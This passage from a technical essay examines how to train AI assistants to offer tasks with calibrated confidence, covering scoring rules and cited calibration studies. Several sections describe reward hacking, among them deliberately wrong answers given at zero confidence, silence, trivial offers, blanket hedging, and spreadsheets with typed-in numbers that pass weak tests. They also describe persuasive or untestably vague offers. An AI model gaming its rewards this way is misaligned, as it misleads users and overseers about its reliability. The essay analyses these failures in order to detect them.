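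The correctness term is necessary because without it, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The expected reward for stating the true chance *p* of being right would be −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0 or 1. The logarithmic score also rewards true probabilities, but even with a reward for correct answers added, it can favor a deliberately wrong answer. An answer with no chance of being right would earn 0, while one with an even chance would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average.

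A model can avoid the Brier penalty by not making an offer. With *b* = 1, *c* = 3 and no interruption cost, an offer with an accurate probability earns 4*p* − 3 − *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which raises the threshold for making an offer from 75% to about 79%. Some researchers write the Brier reward as 1 − (*q* − *y*)², which makes no difference when the model must answer every question. But when the model can choose whether to make an offer, the extra point rewards every offer and lowers the threshold to about 56%. The developer could avoid both distortions by scoring the model's confidence on a fixed set of tasks, whether or not it offers to do them.

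### What calibration training has achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an assessment of its uncertainty and then its confidence. Its accuracy was 62.1%, about the same as the 63.0% of a model trained on correctness alone, and its calibration was far better. But it stated its confidence only after answering, and an assistant needs that estimate before it offers to do a task.

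Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. They trained the first estimate to match the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeeded, and the second to predict whether one particular answer was right. For comparison, they also trained a version that stated its confidence only beforehand. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses the same share as the target for confidence stated after answering, and hands questions to a larger model when that confidence is low. An assistant with access to a larger model could keep some offers that it would otherwise have to drop.

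*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes closest to testing offers by carrying them out. A Qwen2.5-7B agent worked on household tasks in a text simulation, and at every step it stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each task during training, and the Brier score measured how closely its stated chances matched the final result.

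The table gives calibration error in percentage points. For the questions and mathematics problems, "before" means a model trained on correctness alone. For the household tasks, it means the untrained agent, and the ranges cover four versions of the training.

| Test | When the model states its confidence | Error before | Error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | After answering | 37 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
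| Six other sets of questions | After answering | 46 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, 30B model trained on both estimates | After answering | 16 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics, 30B model trained on the advance estimate only | Before answering | 16 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Household tasks, first three steps | During the task | 28 | 5–13 | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |

The fourth row is the most worrying for offers because the advance estimate was almost perfectly calibrated but barely better than chance at predicting which problems the model would solve. A smaller model trained the same way reached 0.68, so the method doesn't always fail this badly.

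Finlay and colleagues also had trouble with the advance estimate in their combined method. When they trained everything together from the start, the advance estimates collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. All attempts at a problem share the same target for this estimate, so its reward varies little between them and the other rewards dominate. They solved this by first training the advance estimate alone, but for the 7-billion-parameter model that took 400 of the 500 training steps. They scored only the later estimate in their main results, so those results don't show how well the trained advance estimate would work for offers.

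In Hathidara's experiment, much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Across all steps, calibration error fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, while average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent still completed about 20% of the tasks.

Training did make the agent better at telling tasks apart. At the first step, before the simulation had responded, its AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a separate check without random sampling, the untrained agent had stated a confidence of exactly 50% at this point for all 64 tasks. Training mainly improved the agent's ranking of tasks, which is what matters for an offer, with no clear gain in distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. But even among the tenth of early steps where the trained agent was most confident, only 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts,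 so with a threshold of 75% it could have offered to do very few tasks.

Hathidara also compared six scoring rules on recorded web-shopping sessions. All six, including the plain distance that pushes estimates towards 0% or 100%, gave similar AUROCs, between 0.82 and 0.88. This is compatible with the derivation of the Brier score, because AUROC measures only the order of the estimates, not how close they are to the true probabilities.

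### Silence and trivial offers

Reinforcement learning could make a model stop offering anything. In the 100-offer example, the average offer scores -0.76 and making no offer scores 0, so the model can improve its score at first by making fewer offers of every kind. Once it makes none, training has no offers left to play out, so the model can't learn that 60 of the original 100 were good.

A developer could make sure the model keeps making offers by starting with supervised examples of good offers, or by starting with a small penalty for failure and raising it later. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues began reinforcement learning with questions that the model sometimes chose to solve and sometimes to delegate, so that it had both choices to learn from. The developer can check whether the model has stopped making offers by tracking the numbers of offers and missed offers during training.

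A model that gets one point for every success could learn to offer only trivial tasks, such as shortening its last reply. People should set the value *b* for each kind of task according to how useful it would be. If shortening a reply is worth 0.05 and the penalty for interrupting is 0.1, the model loses points by offering it, even if it always succeeds. People can also rate the usefulness of offers made before and after training. If the success rate rises while the usefulness ratings fall, the model may be switching to easier tasks.

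### Hedging every offer

A model can also look well calibrated by hedging every offer. A hedge such as "I can try to make a spreadsheet, but it may not work" helps the user only if the assistant reserves it for less reliable offers. In one test of the reward used by Damani and colleagues, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell, but its AUROC didn't improve and its confidence stayed at a few high values. The developer should therefore measure AUROC as well as calibration, and check whether hedged offers fail more often than plain ones.

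Even a model that makes the right number of offers may choose the wrong ones. After supervised training on a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But it correctly decided whether to attempt a question only 79.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% after reinforcement learning.

To test whether their models had learned more than which exams were hard, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues shuffled the models' decisions about whether to solve each question within each exam. The models still solved the same number of questions per exam, but their scores fell by 3.4 to 9.6 points, so the original decisions contained information about individual questions. A developer could likewise shuffle decisions about offers among conversations of the same kind in the same deployment.

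### Success tests that a model can game

During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to pass a test without doing the job well. If the test for the holiday spreadsheet checks only the final balances, a file with typed-in numbers instead of formulas will pass, but the balances will be wrong as soon as the user adds another expense.

Using acceptance as the reward would be worse, because the model could learn to make its offers more persuasive without getting better at the work. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, warns designers not to treat every accepted suggestion as evidence of benefit. The model could also avoid the penalty for failure by making offers too vague to test. Counting such offers as failures removes the incentive to make them.

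As a check, the developer could keep a second, stricter test out of training, apply it to a sample of results, and have people review the same sample. If the pass rate rises on the training test but not on the second one, the model is probably just learning to pass the training test.

### Labels that go out of date

Training can change what a model can do. *SAAS* (2026), which trains models to search only when they need to, notes that a model may learn to answer questions it once had to search for. It therefore re-estimates the need for search from the current model throughout training, and a version without this step did worse. Similarly, old labels could teach a model not to offer tasks it has since learned to do. This problem affects supervised examples and preference pairs more than played-out offers, which always use the current model.

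The developer can check whether the labels are out of date by rerunning a random sample of the training offers at intervals. Some labels will change by chance even if the model's ability doesn't. When Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues tested their models again after reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the labels had changed on average, below the 5.4% they would expect from testing an unchanged model twice. A rate much higher than chance would mean the labels needed replacing.

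Labels from another model can be wrong from the start. The researchers compared how often a model chose to solve a question with how often it could. With its own trained decisions, Qwen3-1.7B chose to solve questions only 0.3 points more often overall than it could. When the researchers replaced those decisions with ones from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the gap grew to 11 points. A developer who trained a small model on a large model's successful offers could therefore teach it to offer tasks it cannot do.

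### New tasks and new deployments

Calibration often gets worse on unfamiliar tasks. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the calibration error was 3 points on questions like those in training and 21 points on the other question sets. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had an error of 3 points on mathematics but 30 points on obscure factual questions, where it answered only 5% correctly.

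Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues found that training on mathematics or science improved two models' decisions about whether to attempt programming problems, raising their scores from 0.36 and 0.41 to as much as 0.64 and 0.63, where 1 is perfect. But the models still chose to attempt 83% to 92% of the problems, though they solved only 57% to 68% in a single attempt.

These tests changed the questions, but an assistant also has to cope with new tools. The developer should keep entire kinds of task and entire sets of tools out of training, then use them to test whether the model can do what it offers. If the training examples include calendars and file tools, for instance, the test could use a ticket-booking system.

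Comparing the model's offers in pairs of deployments with different tool lists would show whether it uses the list. An offer to book tickets should disappear when the developer removes the booking tool and return when the developer restores it. Renaming the tool or adding an unrelated calculator should make no difference, although irrelevant tools did change how often small models made empty promises. If the model passes these checks only with tools it saw in training, it has probably memorised which offers go with which tools.
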